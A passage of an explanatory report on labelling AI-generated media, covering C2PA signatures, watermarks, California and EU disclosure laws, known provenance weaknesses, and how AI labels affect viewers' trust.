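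|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Watermark | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fingerprint | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes | No |
| Metadata and watermark | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Young and colleagues then worked through 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from the three methods, assuming that a generator had used all of them and signed the file on a secure server. Twenty combinations gave high confidence. In each of these, either the file still had a valid manifest with a matching hash, or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. Fingerprints never produced high confidence, and the researchers recommend them mainly for manual investigations.

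A watermark alone failed because it cannot show that a file is an exact copy of what the signer released, and because it gives too little context. If a photographer uses an AI tool to erase a lamppost from a genuine picture of a protest, the tool may add its watermark, and a detector will report AI involvement. Someone trying to discredit the picture can then call it fake. A manifest can include a thumbnail of the original and mark the region that changed, so viewers can see that only the lamppost was removed. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that generators sign their metadata and use a watermark to recover it, and that public tools preferably show only high-confidence results.

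This is sound advice for a newspaper that wants readers to confirm that a photograph is exactly the one it published, but it works less well for social media. According to the table, combining metadata with a watermark survives platforms and gives high confidence. The combination can't do both once a platform has re-encoded the file, because the hash no longer matches.

An AI label also conveys less than a signature. It indicates only that AI made or altered the content, which doesn't require an exact copy. If platforms showed only high-confidence results, they would leave a re-encoded AI video unlabelled even when its watermark was still readable. Young and colleagues allow lower-confidence results if the display clearly sets them apart, and showing them this way seems the better choice for reposted AI content.

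## What the law will require and what a surviving label can show

From 1 January 2027, California will ban large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from the files they handle. The ban is part of the California AI Transparency Act (SB 942), which the state passed in 2024 to make AI companies mark their output. AB 853 extended the act to platforms in October 2025, and SB 1000 and AB 2713 revised it on 30 September 2026. The EU has no equivalent ban. Its detailed marking rules apply to the companies that make AI systems and to those who use them, while platforms have a looser duty to manage risk.

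### What California will require of platforms

AB 2713 did become law. According to CalMatters (2026), it is chapter 856 of the 2026 statutes, and it rewrites AB 853's section on platforms before that section has ever applied. The section covers social media, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than 2 million unique monthly users. Each of them must:

- detect provenance data that is embedded in, attached to or otherwise associated with content;
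- show users whether that data identifies the content as generated or substantially altered by AI, or as captured by a device such as a camera, and name the system or device;
- show whether the content has a digital signature;
- let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link or as a separate download;
- not knowingly strip "system provenance data" or a digital signature from content that users upload, view or download, "to the extent technically feasible".

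System provenance data excludes anything that could reasonably be associated with a particular user, so platforms should still be able to delete locations.

AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) reproduces the original wording, which required the notice to reliably indicate that AI had generated the content. The revised wording requires the notice to indicate what the provenance data identifies. A platform must report the provenance record accurately, but it doesn't have to check whether the record is true or run its own AI detector on files that arrive without a record. A platform could therefore leave the Luma files in the September 2026 upload test unlabelled without breaking this law, because they had no machine-readable signal.

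An earlier version of AB 853 would have let platforms meet the inspection duty by letting users download content with its provenance data attached. Rights holders privately told the bill's author that this would encourage piracy. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the compromise lets users download the data alone, in a format that is hard to attach to unrelated content. The same amendments extended the stripping ban to downloads, which users often repost on other platforms.

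How much the ban achieves will depend on the phrases "knowingly" and "technically feasible". After a year of published tests, a large platform would struggle to argue that it didn't know its software was discarding credentials. On feasibility, a platform could object that resizing a picture breaks its credential, but it can sign a new manifest after resizing. TikTok already signs the files that users download, so signing at that scale is evidently possible. A court might still accept that a separate signature for every thumbnail is too much to require.

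It is also unclear which signals count. The act covers formats that comply or interoperate with widely adopted specifications from "an established standards-setting body", but it does not name any such body. Legislators presumably had C2PA in mind, although it is an industry coalition and not an official standards organisation. IPTC's metadata should qualify easily. SynthID may well not qualify, because it is Google's own technology. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) says the new laws prohibit deleting digital watermarks, but the section on platforms never mentions watermarks.

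AB 853 set the penalty at $5,000 per violation, and each day in breach counts as a separate violation. Only government lawyers such as the attorney general can sue (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). If a court counted one violation a day, a full year of non-compliance would cost about $1.8 million, a negligible sum for Meta or Google, but the penalty would be far larger if the court counted every stripped file.

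### What SB 1000 changed for AI companies

SB 1000 took effect immediately and mostly concerns companies that provide AI generators, whose files reach the platforms. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the changes. The law previously covered only generators with more than a million monthly users, and SB 1000 extends it to any generator publicly accessible in California. These companies must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, where feasible, with the company's name, the system and version, the date, a unique identifier and whether the system created or altered the content. They no longer have to offer users a visible AI notice.

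The hidden disclosure must also be compatible with widely recognised industry standards, which closes a gap in the old law. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued in the same committee's June analysis of SB 1000 that AI companies could have met the old law with formats that platforms had no duty to read. In the September test, platforms mostly failed to label Kling AI's files, which had metadata in neither the C2PA nor the IPTC format.

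People who run downloaded models at home remain the hardest group to reach. From January 2027, websites that offer models for download must not knowingly provide any that don't add the disclosure. The rule will help with ordinary users, but someone who wants to deceive can switch the disclosure off or use a copy downloaded earlier.

### What EU law asks, and of whom

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* divides the article's duties between providers and deployers. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems, must add machine-readable marks to synthetic content. Deployers, who use the systems, must tell people when content is a deepfake. The act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist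 who posts a deepfake of a flood has no duty under Article 50 to disclose it.

Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to a Ropes & Gray note on the amending law. The September upload test therefore fell within the grace period for existing generators. That period has now ended. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

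According to the law firm Covington's reading of the Commission's draft guidelines, a platform that only distributes other people's AI content is not a deployer of the system that made it. The Commission encouraged these platforms to preserve the marks, but that is much weaker than California's ban. A platform that offers its own generator, as TikTok and Meta do, is a provider for that generator's output and has to mark it.

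Platforms' labelling duties in the EU come instead from the Digital Services Act. It requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create, for instance to elections, and to take reasonable and effective measures against them. One measure it lists is marking deepfakes prominently so that users can distinguish them. But this is one option among several, and a platform may argue that other measures deal with the risk. The act doesn't mention Content Credentials or require platforms to keep metadata.

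### What a valid signature proves

Suppose the platforms comply in full, and a viewer in 2027 sees a photograph of a flooded street with a notice that a camera captured it. The signature behind the notice shows that the holder of a particular key signed a particular record. If the signer is honest and the key is secure, the viewer can believe the record. But the photograph may show a flood from 2019, posted with a caption about this morning, or the street may be in another country. The signature does not cover the caption, which is often the most misleading thing about a picture.

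The condition that signers are honest and keys are safe has also proved unreliable. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA specification, its validators and the programme that certifies products. They conclude that C2PA fails to meet its own security goals and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Most of the researchers work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is at the US National Security Agency.

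Their clearest example is a Nikon Z6 III camera that Adam Horshack showed could be made to sign an AI image as if it were a photograph. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which is supposed to warn everyone that signatures made with its key are no longer trustworthy. Months later, Adobe's inspection tool still reported the image's signature as valid, while another certified validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed the user that the certificate had been revoked.

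C2PA's definition of a valid manifest assumes that nobody has revoked the certificate, but C2PA made checking optional for privacy reasons. A validator may have to query the certificate authority about a specific certificate, and the request can reveal what somebody is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer validators to download whole lists of revoked certificates, which reveals less, but the specification forbids this.

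The researchers found other weaknesses:

- **Timestamps.** Nothing in the signed data refers to the trusted timestamp, so someone can replace it undetected, and validators then display the wrong date.
- **Unprotected parts of the file.** The standard lets signers leave some bytes outside the signature's protection. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put the GPS position there, and a certified validator displayed a false location after the researchers changed it.
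- **Expiry.** An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.
- **Certification.** C2PA certifies products largely on their makers' own reports, without examining the source code or how the product behaves.

In the cases the researchers illustrate, nobody altered the protected pixels of a signed picture and kept the original signature valid. The failures come from misused keys, unprotected fields and careless checking, and most of them look fixable. C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 of the specification in January 2026, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

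The findings undermine the "captured by a camera" notice more than the AI label, because someone passing off a fake has a strong reason to want a camera's signature on it and much less reason to forge evidence that it is AI-generated. The false date and location are worrying for the same reason, since a journalist most needs to establish when and where a photograph of a flood was taken.

### Labels on the wrong pictures

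Some people, however, want a real picture to look synthetic, such as a politician embarrassed by it. In Microsoft's January 2026 study, Young and colleagues use the term "reversals" for attacks that make authentic media appear synthetic or synthetic media appear authentic. The easiest reversal is to write the unsigned IPTC value for AI content into a genuine photograph.

The California law could do some harm. Young and colleagues warned that it might spread insecure metadata, since a platform that must detect, display and preserve provenance data may also pass on false data. SB 1000 has since narrowed the definition of provenance data to formats that follow accepted standards, but an unsigned IPTC field still seems to qualify. AB 2713 helps a little by requiring platforms to show whether a digital signature is present, but few viewers will know that an unsigned AI notice deserves less trust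 than a signed one. Platforms could explain this in the label.

Labels can also mislead when no one intends to deceive. In May 2024 Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI" when it found industry-standard AI signals in the file. Photographers, including former White House photographer Pete Souza, soon saw the label on pictures they had taken themselves. Souza suspected that a change to Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it. Meta explained that some pictures with minor AI retouching contained the same signals as fully generated ones. In July it changed the wording to "AI info", and in September it moved the label for edited pictures into the post's menu.

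The metadata in such cases could be accurate, since the photographer had used an AI tool and the file recorded it. Meta's mistake was to label these pictures "Made with AI", which most people would take to mean that the scene never happened. But hiding the notice in a menu wasn't a good remedy either, because a small AI edit can change what a picture means. IPTC's vocabulary has a separate value for real pictures with AI-generated elements added, so a platform that read it could label them differently from wholly AI-generated pictures.

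SB 1000 deals with part of this problem by exempting "minor modification" from the hidden disclosure. The exempt changes listed in the enacted text include adjustments to brightness and colour, sharpening, resizing, cropping and noise removal (CalMatters, 2026). An AI-assisted crop therefore needs no such disclosure, although it can mislead if it removes the one person whose presence explains the scene. Platforms must flag content that AI has "substantially altered", but the act does not define "substantially".

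### What a missing label is worth

Most posts will have no AI label, so it matters what viewers can infer from a missing one. Suppose 300 of 1,000 posts are AI-made, and the platform labels a third of them and never labels a real post. These numbers are illustrative, although Rijsbosch and colleagues also found labels on a third of the deepfakes in their field study. The platform leaves 900 posts unlabelled, of which 200 are AI-made, so an unlabelled post has about a 22% chance of being AI-made.

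The missing label should lower the viewer's estimate of the chance only from 30% to 22%.

If a share *p* of posts is AI-made and the platform labels a share *s* of those, the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made is *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*). With *p* still at 30%, labelling three-quarters of AI-made posts would lower that chance to about 10%, and labelling 90% would lower it to about 4%. A missing label therefore becomes informative only once the platform labels nearly all AI-made posts.

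California's law may not get platforms that far, because its display duty depends on provenance data that many AI files will still lack when they reach the platform. The average also overstates *s* for the posts that matter most. Someone faking a war crime has a much stronger reason to remove the signal than a company advertising shoes with an AI image. For posts like the faked war crime, *s* may be close to zero, in which case viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing label.

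False labels barely affect this calculation, but they do affect how far viewers can trust a label they see. If the platform in the example also labelled 1% of real posts, it would add seven wrong labels to the 100 correct ones, and about 93% of labelled posts would still be AI-made. If only 3% of posts were AI-made, as might be true among professional news photographs, there would be ten correct labels and about ten wrong ones, so about half of the labelled posts would be real.

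### How labels affect viewers

Some viewers may take a missing label as a sign that a post is real. Becker gave this as one of his reasons for SB 1000, arguing that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) had already measured a similar effect with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In one experiment, 1,568 people recruited online saw true and false headlines and said whether they would consider sharing each one. One group saw no labels and would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. A second group saw some of the false headlines marked as false, and would consider sharing 16.1% of the marked ones and 36.2% of the unmarked ones.

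If a platform marked a third of its false headlines, matching the labelling rate in the example, and the effects stayed the same size, people would share about 29.5% of false headlines overall, almost exactly as many as with no labels. The extra sharing of unmarked headlines would nearly cancel the drop in sharing of marked ones. This is a rough calculation, and the extra sharing might well be smaller when labels are rare. The experiment also used fact-checkers' warnings about text, and "false" is a much stronger word than "AI-generated".

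Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested AI labels directly in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, with 4,976 participants in the US and UK. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, even when the headline was true or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. If the side effect on unlabelled content shrinks in proportion, both it and the label's benefit would be small. The result also shows that a wrong AI label can make people doubt an honest photographer's work.

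Pennycook and colleagues avoided the side effect by marking true headlines as well as false ones for a third group. People in that group would have shared 26.9% of the unmarked false headlines, slightly fewer than people who saw no marks at all. Presumably they now took an unmarked headline to be unchecked instead of approved.

California's AB 853 requires cameras and phones to embed provenance data by default, where feasible, but only if they are first produced for sale in the state from 2028 onwards. Older phones will keep taking unsigned photographs for years. Until most of them are gone, a real picture of a flood will often have no label to distinguish it from a fake.
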